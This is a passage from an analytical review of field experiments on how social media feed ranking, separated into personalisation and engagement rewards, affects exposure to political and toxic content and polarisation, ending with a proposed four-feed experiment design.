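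Switching on and switching off seem to affect political views by different amounts. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05 by a rough calculation from the published figures.

One explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that a chronological feed for these people would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched, a difference of 9 percentage points. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of what it had introduced them to stayed in their feeds.

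This may also help explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram. Switching off an algorithm that people have used for years reveals only the part of its effect that disappears within a few months, so the experiment would miss any longer-lasting change the algorithm had already made.

Another possible explanation is that the people in the two groups differed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups more alike and still found the asymmetry, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

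### Why the X result does not belong to either feature

Gauthier and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see on the chronological feed and on "For you", which also draws on accounts they do not follow:

| Average content | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
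| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The difference in likes could arise without an engagement reward. Posts on a chronological feed are newer, so they have had less time to collect likes. A feed that draws on the whole platform also has more posts with many likes to choose from. Even if an engagement reward did raise the number of likes, it may not have caused the shift towards conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues note that an algorithm's effects can also depend on the platform owner's preferences.

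The evidence on personalisation is no clearer. On the chronological feed, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content that Democrats saw and 52.4% of what Republicans and independents saw. On the algorithmic feed, the figures were 9.3% and 54.2%. The gap between the groups narrowed slightly, from 47.0 to 44.9 percentage points, although personalised ranking should widen it. This is probably because people's choices of whom to follow had already deeply divided the chronological feed, while the algorithm added posts from a wider pool. For posts by activists, however, the algorithm favoured each user's own side.

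A shift to the right also isn't necessarily polarisation, since both sides could move by the same amount. In this experiment, the change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. That would have increased the distance between the parties' supporters on policy, even though affective polarisation did not change. The sample was too small to test reliably whether the groups responded differently.

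### Random recommendations in India

A chronological feed on Facebook or X is still personal because it shows posts from the accounts a person follows. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million users, where followed accounts matter little. From February 2023, the platform replaced personalised recommendations with random ones for about 2 million people and kept its algorithm for a comparison group of about 6 million. The analysis covers 231,814 of these 8 million people, each an active user of the Hindi version.

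Kalra studied how the change affected exposure to toxic posts, particularly those attacking India's Muslim minority. He measured toxicity with Google's Perspective software, which estimates how likely a text is to make someone leave a discussion. The table gives averages per user for the first month.

| Outcome | Algorithm | Random recommendations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 246.7 | 211.2 | −14% |
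| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts as a share of all views | 7.6% | 6.5% | −14% |

An abstract of the study attributes the 27% fall mainly to reduced use by people with a high interest in toxic posts (repeated in the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of a talk by Kalra, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, 2026). In the table, the fall appears at first sight to be split evenly between less viewing and a lower toxic share, because a 14% fall in each combines to give 27%.

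But some of the fall in the toxic share comes from reduced use. The 20% of users whose feeds had been most toxic before the experiment cut their viewing by 23%, more than any other group. That lowers the toxic share of all views even if nobody's feed changes. The toxic share of the average user's views fell by only 9%, from 7.4% to 6.8%. Reduced use therefore probably accounts for more than half of the effect, so the 27% is a poor measure of how toxic the algorithm's choices were.

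### Why random delivery removes popularity too

The platform's algorithm uses past engagement to describe each user's tastes as a list of numbers. It describes each post in the same way and recommends the posts that best match the user. In the experiment, the platform replaced treated users' numbers every day with random ones close to the average. Its recommendations then no longer reflected what those users had watched or liked, although they were not purely random.

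Kalra found that replacing individual tastes with average ones made the posts in users' feeds less popular as well as removing personalisation. On average, the posts that treated users saw had 58% fewer views, 50% fewer likes and 66% fewer shares than those the comparison group saw. This happened because the random numbers did not match the tastes of real users, and so did not select the posts that real users liked.

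The experiment therefore removed personalisation, ranking by popularity, and any advantage that posts gained from likes and shares. A third group that saw the platform's most viewed posts would have helped to separate these effects. Comparing that group with the algorithm group would have come closer to the effect of personalisation, and comparing it with the random-delivery group would have shown the effect of popularity. Isolating the engagement reward would take a fourth group, in which everyone saw the same list of posts, ranked by views with extra weight for likes and shares.

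Random delivery raised the number of toxic posts viewed from 10 to 13 among the fifth of users whose feeds had been least toxic, and lowered it from 38 to about 19 among the fifth whose feeds had been most toxic. Removing a reward from a shared list would change everybody's feed in the same direction, so this convergence probably comes mainly from the loss of personalised recommendations. However, it is a convergence in exposure to toxic posts, not in the distance between left and right. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, Kalra found no difference in political attitudes and could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points.

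The original plan might have revealed more about personalisation. The registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), described several groups with different degrees of personalisation, which would have been similar to testing several values of λ. The 2025 paper reports one group with random recommendations and uses a model to simulate the intermediate degrees.

### Facebook's 2018 update

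Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of January 2018 kept the algorithm but changed its weights. Posts that people shared, commented on or reacted to gained an advantage over posts that people only clicked. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported from leaked documents that a like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30.

Germano and colleagues treat the update as an increase in η, the engagement reward. They acknowledge that it also increased personalisation, because Facebook multiplied the points for interactions from people who were not direct contacts by 0.3 to 0.5. A comment worth 30 points from a friend would be worth 9 to 15 from a stranger, so two people with different friends could see the same post at different positions in their feeds. Counting other groups' clicks at 0.3 to 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 in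 the ranking rule with λ. The comparison is loose because Facebook's groups were circles of friends, not political sides.

Germano and colleagues estimated the update's effect using difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in a group exposed to the update and subtracts the change in a less exposed group. In Italy, they used Ipsos surveys from June 2017 to June 2018 and compared people who relied on the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. In the United States, they used six Pew surveys from 2016 to 2019 and compared Facebook users with users of other social media.

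| Country and outcome | Average before the update | Estimated effect (standard error) | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, non-moderate political position | 36% | +4.6 points (1.7) | 0.10 |
| Italy, affective polarisation | 1.21 | +0.067 (0.030) | 0.12 |
| United States, non-moderate political position | 19% | +7.2 points (3.4) | 0.19 |

The text of the study, in both the 2025 and 2026 versions, gives the effect on affective polarisation as around 0.9 standard deviations. This must be an error, because the estimate is 0.067 and the standard deviation is 0.57, which gives 0.12. The text reports the other effects as fractions, such as 1/11 and 1/6, so "0.9" may be a slip for 1/9. The correct effect is small, whereas 0.9 would be extraordinary for a change in ranking weights.

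### The Italian election

Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. Germano and colleagues found no sign that the Italian groups were diverging on political position before January 2018. But Italy held a general election on 4 March, and the effect on political position became significant only from the third month after the update. The election could explain that timing about as well as a slow response to Facebook's update could.

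Their estimates account for any trend that affected everyone in a region equally, but not for an effect of the election that was stronger among people who followed politics online. Such an effect is plausible because the Five Star Movement, the party that won the most votes, had organised largely on the internet.

Germano and colleagues addressed this objection by leaving out January to March 2018 and comparing the second half of 2017 with April to December 2018. The effects grew slightly, to 5.0 percentage points for political position and 0.080 for affective polarisation. The results are therefore unlikely to come only from a temporary rise in tension during the campaign. A lasting effect of the election is still possible, since every later survey took place after the vote.

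The measure of affective polarisation is especially sensitive to elections. Respondents to the Italian surveys rated how likely they were to vote for each party, from 0 to 10, rather than how warmly they felt towards it. The index measures how unequal those ratings are. Suppose two parties each have half the vote. Someone who gives them 7 and 3 scores 1.4 on the index. If that person makes up their mind and gives them 9 and 1, the score rises to 2.0, a rise of about one standard deviation, even if they dislike the other party no more than before.

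These questions were also missing from the surveys in February and March 2018 and appeared in only some of the December 2017 interviews, so the data on affective polarisation are thinnest around the update and the election.

### Who was exposed to the update

The Italian surveys did not ask about Facebook either. Germano and colleagues used reliance on the internet as a stand-in for Facebook use, arguing that Facebook was by far the largest social network in Italy, used by about 60% of the population and nearly 80% of internet users. But with use that widespread, many people in the comparison group must have used Facebook too.

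Suppose 80% of people who relied on the internet for politics used Facebook, compared with 50% of everyone else. The two groups would then differ in Facebook use by only 30 percentage points. For the update to produce a 4.6-point difference between them, it would have to make about 15 in every 100 Facebook users give up a moderate position. That seems implausibly many, unless the update mainly affected people who went online for politics.

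Putting people in the wrong group normally makes a real effect look smaller, so it cannot explain why an effect appeared. The larger problem is that the effects of anything else that changed online in 2018 would also count as effects of Facebook.

The American surveys did include questions about Facebook, which makes the comparison more direct, but the evidence is weaker in other ways. Only three of the surveys came before the update, too few to establish whether the groups had been moving in parallel. The estimate ranges from 4.4 to 7.3 points depending on the controls, and the lowest figure is not significant at the 5% level. The surveys also lacked the questions needed to measure affective polarisation, so the evidence for that result comes only from Italy.

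The mix of people using Facebook may also have changed. In March 2018, news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. If moderate users were more likely than others to leave after the scandal, the remaining users would have been more extreme on average even if no one's views had changed.

The update reached all users at once, so the surveys could pick up effects that small experiments miss. But even if the update caused the whole increase, the surveys could not show whether the reward for comments and shares or the extra weight on friends was responsible, because either could increase polarisation.

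Data on users' friends could help separate the two effects. If the extra weight on friends was responsible, polarisation should have risen mainly among people whose friends shared their politics. A similar rise among people with politically mixed friends would suggest that the engagement reward was responsible.

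## Reading field experiments that changed one feature

Several field experiments changed less at once than Facebook's 2018 update did. To isolate the engagement reward, researchers would have to change only the weight on likes and shares, keeping each user's candidate posts and degree of personalisation the same. To isolate personalisation, they would have to change only whose behaviour affects each user's ranking. The experiments below do neither, but some still put limits on how large an effect could be.

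### Removing reshared posts from Facebook

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed reshares, which are posts that somebody passes on from another account, from the feeds of a random set of consenting Facebook users. A control group kept the standard feed. The experiment lasted three months during the 2020 US election campaign.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* reports that users whose feeds had reshares removed saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less overall, clicked on partisan news less, and knew less about current events. Their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change.

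A share delivers a copy of the post to the sharer's friends and adds to the post's score. The experiment removed only the copies, so it did not test the engagement reward, even though a share is a highlight.

Suppose 5,000 people share an article posted by a newspaper. In the feed without reshares, someone who follows the newspaper could still see the original post, which would keep any ranking advantage it got from the 5,000 shares. Someone who doesn't follow the newspaper but has a friend who shared the article would no longer see the friend's copy. If the feed instead kept reshares but gave shares zero weight in the ranking, the original post would lose its advantage, but the friend's copy could still appear.

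Removing reshares also changed how personal the feed was, because the reshares a user sees depend on who their friends are. A user with mostly conservative friends probably lost mostly conservative reshares. Removing reshares had no detectable effect on opinions, but this result reflects the combined effect of less viral content, less politics and less material chosen by friends. It doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of the engagement reward, which can also promote original posts.

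### Ranking by stated preferences on Twitter

An experiment on Twitter in February 2023 kept the feed personalised but changed the signal used to rank it. Working without Twitter's cooperation, the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about each tweet.

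Of the political tweets that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. Like other experiments with chronological feeds, this comparison has the problem of changing personalisation and engagement weights together.

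Tweets from the other side made up 16% of political tweets in the algorithm's selection, compared with 11% in the chronological one. Tweets from the user's own side made up 50% and 48%, respectively. A feed can therefore make people feel worse about their opponents while showing them more of what those opponents write.

A third ranking is more informative for separating the two features. The researchers asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and scored the answers as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. They then built each user a new list from the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets that user had rated. This list was still personalised, but it was based on what users said they wanted instead of what the algorithm expected them to engage with.

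The new list contained less anger, less hostility and fewer strongly partisan tweets than the algorithm's list. The study measured partisanship by a tweet's distance from the political centre on a scale from −2 to +2, which is audience extremism applied to what the feed showed instead of what people clicked. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side. The new list was less hostile towards the user's own side but not towards the other side. Extremism can therefore fall while the lists of left-leaning and right-leaning users move further apart.

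Even this comparison changed more than the signal, because about half of the tweets available for the new list came from the chronological feed, whereas the algorithm's list contained only its own choices. Picking ten tweets at random from the combined pool would have moved most averages about halfway towards those of the chronological feed. If both feeds had similar numbers of political tweets, random selection alone would have reduced the share of those tweets expressing hostility from 46% to about 42%. A random selection would have been a better baseline than the algorithm's list.

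The new list was probably also more personal than the old one, because it depended entirely on the user's own answers, while an engagement-based ranking also draws on other people's behaviour. This could help explain why the other side's tweets disappeared. The researchers built the new list afterwards from existing ratings, and nobody used it as a feed, so it provides no evidence about lasting attitudes.

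### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers can control a ranking more fully if they write it themselves. The social network Bluesky allows this, because outsiders can build feeds for its users. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), by William Brady and colleagues, reports an experiment with 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each used one of three feeds, chosen at random:

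- The engagement-based feed started with the posts that had received the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week. It then selected those most similar to posts the user had liked before.
- The chronological feed showed recent posts from Bluesky in general.
- The "diversified extremity" feed also selected posts that the user was likely to engage with, but it moved political posts down if they were toxic or came from very frequent posters, and up if they were constructive. A very frequent poster was someone who posted more than five times in 24 hours.

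The engagement-based feed was therefore personalised, and it differed from the chronological feed in personalisation, ranking by popularity and the use of likes all at once. Bluesky's own chronological feed shows only accounts the user follows, but the experiment's chronological feed drew on the whole platform, so switching to it removed more personalisation than switching to a chronological feed did in the experiments on Facebook and X.

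The engagement-based and diversified feeds are more alike, since both matched popular posts to the user's tastes. They differed in how they treated toxic posts and prolific authors, which a platform could adjust without changing the weight of a like. Brady and colleagues also describe splitting posts evenly between followed and unfollowed accounts when preparing the diversified feed. If the engagement-based feed had no such split, the two feeds also differed in how much they relied on accounts the user followed.

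After the election, users of the engagement-based feed saw 57.3% more political posts than users of the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports a rise in moral outrage and political content of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The diversified feed showed less toxic content and less outrage than the engagement-based one.

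It also showed slightly fewer constructive posts, although its formula promoted them. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. Very frequent posters wrote more constructive and more toxic posts than other people, so moving their posts down reduced both kinds. And about 10% of the posts that the software classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based feed tended to promote. Something similar could happen with η. If the people who like extreme articles also like something else more than others do, a reward for likes will promote both.

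### Popular posts and posts from followed accounts

Brady and colleagues tried to separate the effects of personalisation and popularity by dividing the posts in users' feeds into two groups. They treated posts from accounts the user followed as the personalised component and posts from other accounts as the popularity component. The share of toxic posts peaked at 15.8% among posts from other accounts and 10.0% among those from followed accounts. They conclude that popularity amplified toxic political content more than personalisation did.

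This conclusion doesn't follow, because the two groups of posts may have differed before ranking. People choose whom to follow and may avoid unpleasant accounts. If 4% of posts from followed accounts and 8% of posts from other accounts were toxic, the ranking would have multiplied toxicity by 2.5 among followed accounts and by about 2 among the others, which would reverse the conclusion. Measuring amplification requires knowing the toxicity of the posts available from each source as well as of the posts shown.

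Dividing posts into those from followed accounts and those from other accounts doesn't match the two features either. The engagement-based feed chose posts from unfollowed accounts partly by their similarity to what the user had liked, so those posts were personalised too. A randomised experiment would use the same pool of popular posts for everyone, but show some users a selection matched to their tastes and all the others a single shared list.

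The comparison also concerns toxicity, which is not a measure of political distance. A popular post that insults one party could appear in everyone's feed without changing the left–right gap in exposure.

### What Bluesky users believed about others

Compared with users of the chronological feed, users of the engagement-based feed thought people on Bluesky were more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. This is a change in perceived polarisation, which can increase even if users don't become more hostile themselves.

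Unexpectedly, people whose feeds promoted toxic content thought others were less tolerant of it than people with chronological feeds did. Participants estimated, on a scale from −50 to 50, how acceptable others on Bluesky would find it if they posted toxic political content. The average was 5.2 points lower with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one before the election, and 4.8 points lower afterwards. Brady suggests in Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often attract criticism, which may make them look less acceptable.

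Kellogg Insight reports that users underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts, and the survey results support this. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the reverse, that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts.

Participants' own political positions did not detectably change. Brady and colleagues measured how extreme their views were on six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. Before the election, average extremity was 0.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. After the election, it was 0.4 points higher. The 95% confidence intervals exclude increases of more than about 1.8 points. The diversified feed differed from the engagement-based one by about 0.2 points in both periods.

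Small effects on other attitudes would have been hard to find in the Bluesky study. An earlier plan called for 1,600 participants, and the published peer reviews show that a referee objected that a study of that size could detect only effects of 0.10 standard deviations or more. The referee noted that a field experiment with more than 17,000 people had found effects on affective polarisation of 0.03 to 0.06. The final study was only slightly larger than the plan, and 1,475 people completed it.

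Participants' behaviour fits the engagement-reward theory better than their opinions do. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic, moral, emotional or partisan posts, and small groups on the platform produced most of the extreme posts and most of the engagement with them. If so, rewarding engagement gives those groups influence over what everyone else sees. The experiment could not measure how large that effect is because it never varied the reward alone.

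### Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook

Other experiments changed the political balance of a feed, which personalisation is supposed to affect. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 American users from September to December 2020. For about half of them, Facebook moved down all content, political or not, from friends, groups and Pages that shared the user's political leaning.

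| Share of content seen | Usual feed | Like-minded sources moved down |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The gap between the user's own side and the other side fell by about three quarters, from 33 percentage points to about 8. If the pattern was similar for liberals and conservatives, the difference between the average political positions of the sources each group saw also shrank by about three quarters. Few changes to a ranking rule would reduce that difference by so much.

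Uncivil content also fell, from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, and content from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%. People engaged less with like-minded sources in total because they saw fewer posts from them. They were more likely to engage with the posts they did see, so engagement with these sources fell less than exposure to them.

Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03. They also estimated effects for subgroups, such as people with extreme views or unusually one-sided feeds, and none of the 272 results was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

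This is strong evidence that a more balanced set of sources does little to change attitudes within three months, but weaker evidence about personalisation. Unlike at λ = 0, the feeds stayed personalised, and Facebook added another rule that depended on the user, moving conservative sources down for conservatives and liberal sources down for liberals. A platform could also remove personalisation without balancing anyone's sources if the most popular posts came mainly from one side.

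Nyhan and colleagues also point out that reducing like-minded content might depolarise people less than increasing it would polarise them, so their result may not apply to increasing it. The experiment on X makes this a serious possibility, because switching the algorithm on changed political views but switching it off did not.

The experiment also left the feedback loop between users unchanged. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, and about one in 20,000 of them was in the treated group. Even if the treatment led them to like very different posts, they could hardly affect which posts became popular. The experiment measured how people respond to a different feed on an otherwise unchanged platform.

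### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues controlled political balance more tightly in their experiments on a site resembling YouTube. In the slanted system, three of the four recommendations matched the politics of the last video, compared with two in the balanced system. The researchers set this political mix, which was the difference between the systems. Both used real YouTube recommendations and responded to what the user had just watched.

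In the ranking rule with λ, by contrast, each group's clicks determine the mix. If right-leaning users clicked only slightly more on right-leaning videos, full personalisation might change the mix far less than the slanted system did. The experiments therefore test how a given political mix affects people, but not what mix a personalised ranking would produce.

They also help check whether the slant reinforced itself. Suppose a user starts with a liberal video and picks at random from each set of recommendations. In the slanted system, the chance of choosing a liberal video is 75% the first time, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%, because the user sometimes picks a conservative video, which makes the next recommendations lean conservative. The average is 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced system, so the recommendations alone should shift viewing by 12 percentage points.

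The observed shift was 12 points for conservatives and 6 for liberals. Slanted recommendations changed what people watched no more than expected from the change in supply, so there is no sign that users' choices amplified the effect. However, with only four choices per session, amplification that built up slowly would have been hard to detect.

Attitudes changed very little, with two exceptions in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Conservatives who received slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1 than those who received balanced ones. For moderates who started with a conservative video, the difference was 0.05. The second experiment, on the same issue but with participants from another recruitment service, found neither difference. The first three experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so the mix of recommendations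 is unlikely to have large short-term effects.

The fourth experiment varied extremity instead of balance. Participants could not choose their videos and watched a fixed sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. In the theory of Germano and colleagues, an engagement reward makes popular items more extreme, so this experiment is closer to the effect of η on exposure, but it involved no ranking or likes. Across all four experiments, Liu and colleagues found only minimal changes in attitudes.

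### A personalised feed against a shared popularity feed

The cleanest field test of personalisation would compare a personalised feed with one that ranks the same posts by popularity for everyone. None of the experiments above included that second feed.

Some experiments provide only half of the comparison needed to measure the effect of personalisation. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one by Ludwig and colleagues, which gave 750 people either no recommendations or news recommendations based on article content. The emotional tone of the recommendations varied between versions. Prolonged use of the version that favoured negative articles increased affective polarisation, while a version with a balanced tone reduced ideological polarisation. The survey also describes another experiment that compared popularity-based recommendations with none. Subtracting one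 result from the other would not give the effect of personalisation, because the experiments also differed in their participants, items and outcomes.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, which gives researchers an opportunity to make the direct comparison. The Act defines profiling as EU data protection law does, as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

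How useful such a feed is for research depends on what the platform replaces profiling with. If it shows everyone in a country the same popular posts and keeps the same weights on likes and shares, the feed comes close to λ = 0 with η unchanged. Comparing it with the usual feed would then measure the effect of personalisation with the reward on, or B − E in the earlier notation. If the platform instead offers a chronological feed of followed accounts, the comparison has the same problems as the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram.

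Keeping the weights the same can be difficult. If a platform multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular reader will react, it has to replace those predictions when it stops profiling readers. It could use the average chance across all readers, which would leave the reward roughly unchanged. If it counted likes instead, the reward might become stronger or weaker at the same time as personalisation ended.

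Comparing people who choose the option with people who don't would not solve the problem either. Platforms don't have to make it the default, so the people who use it have sought it out and may differ from the rest, as those who had chosen X's chronological feed did. A difference in polarisation between the two groups could have existed before either saw any posts.

### What each experiment changed

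The Twitter and Bluesky experiments each have two rows because they contain two different comparisons.

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect on content seen | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook reshares | Reshared posts disappeared | Original posts and any ranking advantage from shares | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | None detected |
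| Twitter, algorithm against chronological feed | Personalisation, engagement weights, recency and the pool of tweets | The users, who rated both feeds | More anger and hostility; more tweets from the other side | Users felt worse about the other side immediately after reading |
| Twitter, stated preferences against algorithm | The signal, the pool of tweets and probably the degree of personalisation | The users; ranking stayed personal | Less anger and hostility; fewer tweets from the other side | No test of lasting attitudes |
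| Brady and colleagues, engagement-based against chronological feed | Personalisation, popularity and the use of likes | The platform and the period | More political, outraged and toxic posts | More perceived hostility; no detected change in the extremity of users' own views |
| Brady and colleagues, diversified against engagement-based feed | The treatment of toxic posts, constructive posts and frequent posters | Personal selection by likely engagement | Fewer toxic and outraged posts | No detected change in the extremity of users' own views |
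| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded sources moved down | The rest of Facebook's personalised ranking | Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% | None detected; effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out |
| Liu and colleagues, first three experiments | Political mix of recommendations, from 2:2 to 3:1 | The site, the issue and the method of choosing the first video | More recommendations matching the last video | Little or none in the short term |

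## Building a field experiment that separates the two

A field experiment that separates personalised ranking from engagement rewards has to run all four conditions on real users. The main obstacle is getting control over the ranking. Researchers can get it by working with a platform, building custom feeds on an open network, or reranking an existing feed with a browser extension.

| Route | Who chooses the pool of posts | Can researchers switch off each feature? | Main drawback |
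|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a platform | The platform | Yes, if the platform agrees | Platforms rarely agree, and their interests limit the design |
| Custom feed on an open network | The researchers | Yes | A smaller audience, which can leave for other feeds |
| Browser extension | Mostly the platform | No, unless the extension replaces the whole list | Works only on computers, and recruitment is expensive |

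### Platforms and custom feeds

Researchers who partner with a platform can change the ranking on phones as well as computers, for millions of people or for whole communities at once. But Greenwood and Garg (2026) point out in *Paper Skygest* that such partnerships are rare and that the platform's interests constrain the experiment.

Bluesky offers an alternative because it lets anyone publish a feed. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed owner's server, which returns a ranked list of posts for Bluesky to display. Bluesky puts no limits on what the list contains, so the server can randomly assign each user to a condition and return a different list for each condition. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) reports roughly 40,000 custom feeds from 18,000 creators.

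Finding users is harder than writing the ranking rule. Greenwood and Garg's feed shows people what the accounts they follow post about research papers. It attracted about 1,000 users a day without advertising or payment, but about half of those who got past its five consent notices hardly came back after the first week. Users can also swipe to another feed at any time, which weakens the treatment. An experiment on polarisation also needs enough users on both the left and the right.

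The same feed provides a measure of position bias outside the laboratory. Users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never got higher than fifth. If position were the only cause, each place higher would multiply attention by about 1.4, compared with the 1.09 that D'Ignazi and colleagues measured. Some of the difference must have other causes, since the feed puts the newest posts first, but the result fits the earlier suggestion that position bias is stronger on real feeds.

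### What a browser extension can change

An extension needs no permission from the platform. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users, which the journal *Science* published in 2025 under another title. It worked as follows:

1. A participant opened the "For You" feed, and X's server sent a batch of about 35 posts, including five advertisements.
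2. The extension intercepted the batch and sent the text to the researchers' server.
3. One language model picked out the political posts. Another checked each of these for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party's supporters and support for political violence.
4. The server moved posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes, and returned the new list to the browser.

This added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. The control groups had the same delay, so it cannot explain any difference in results.

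For the first three days, the extension did not change the order of posts. It then moved hostile posts down for some participants, whose exposure to them fell by 91% relative to a control group. They ended the experiment 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, and participants ended 2.5 degrees colder than their control group.

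*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, 9,386 participants saw either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings. Two rankings reordered posts by how constructive they were, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. The other three added or substituted posts: news from reliable outlets, posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, or posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations.

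The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party fell by 1.5 degrees, though this was significant only at the 10% level. The study compares this fall with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues reported, but their figure is for warmth towards the other party alone.

Both experiments rank posts by content, so neither tests personalisation or an engagement reward. A post moves down because a language model classifies it as hostile, regardless of who has liked it. The Challenge added news based on what each participant had been viewing, but no other group received the same kind of news without personalisation.

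An extension also receives a list that the platform has already personalised. X selects each batch using its own weights and its predictions about the reader. If an extension sorts the batch by total likes, two users still see different lists because they started with different posts. Even if it ignores likes, the reward has already influenced which posts are in the batch.

The extension could replace the whole list with posts from the researchers' own pool, but it would then amount to a custom feed that works only on computers. Piccardi and colleagues used such a pool only for the hostile posts they added, which they took from the feeds of other participants with the same politics.

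### Four feeds from one pool of posts

With custom feeds, all four conditions can draw on the same pool of posts, such as every post from a fixed list of news outlets over the past 24 hours. The researchers label each post with a topic and a political stance. They should leave out posts from accounts a user follows, because these would make the feed personalised even at λ = 0.

The ranking rule with λ and η needs only one addition, a discount for the post's age, which the server multiplies by the points from each click.

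People on a real feed can like a post without opening it, so the plan has to specify how much such a like counts. Counting it as η fits the rule, since η is the amount a highlight adds to a click. The conditions without a reward also need a measure to rank posts by, so the researchers must be able to record when someone opens a post, which public counts of likes and reposts don't show.

Personalisation requires a definition of similar users. Political groups are the simplest choice and match the way audience polarisation is calculated. To imitate a commercial platform more closely, the researchers could score posts for each user by the behaviour of, say, the 500 people whose past clicks were most like that user's. They should choose those 500 using data collected before the experiment, because otherwise each condition would change who counts as similar. The random-group control would then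 use 500 people chosen at random.

Highlights will be scarcer than in the laboratory. In the control groups of Piccardi and colleagues, participants liked just under 5% of the posts they viewed and reshared less than 1%. At that rate, 1,000 users who each view 30 posts a day would produce about 1,500 likes a day. In a pool of 300 posts, that is five likes per post, or fewer than two from each of three political groups. With so few likes, the personalised lists at η = 100 would depend largely on chance, so a moderate reward and a smaller pool would work better.

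The four feeds should also contain the same amount of politics. On Bluesky, an engagement-based feed showed users far more political posts than a chronological one, and a similar difference between the four feeds could affect polarisation by itself. A fixed template prevents this, because the ranking rule determines only which post fills each place. For example, every list of 30 posts could have 12 political ones in the same places, two on each of six topics, with one of each pair less than six hours old.

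If a reward polarises people partly by showing them more politics, the template removes that part of its effect. The experiment then measures whether the reward favours more divisive posts among comparable ones. Estimating the full effect would require four more feeds without the template.

Running such an experiment takes a lot of engineering. The supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a system that collects Bluesky's public posts, filters and classifies them, selects candidates for each user, scores them and makes final adjustments. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software to make such feeds easier to create.

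### Active controls

Reranking can affect people for reasons unrelated to the ranking rule. For example, the feed may load more slowly or lack posts that people expected to see. An active control is a group that experiences the same disruption without the feature under study.

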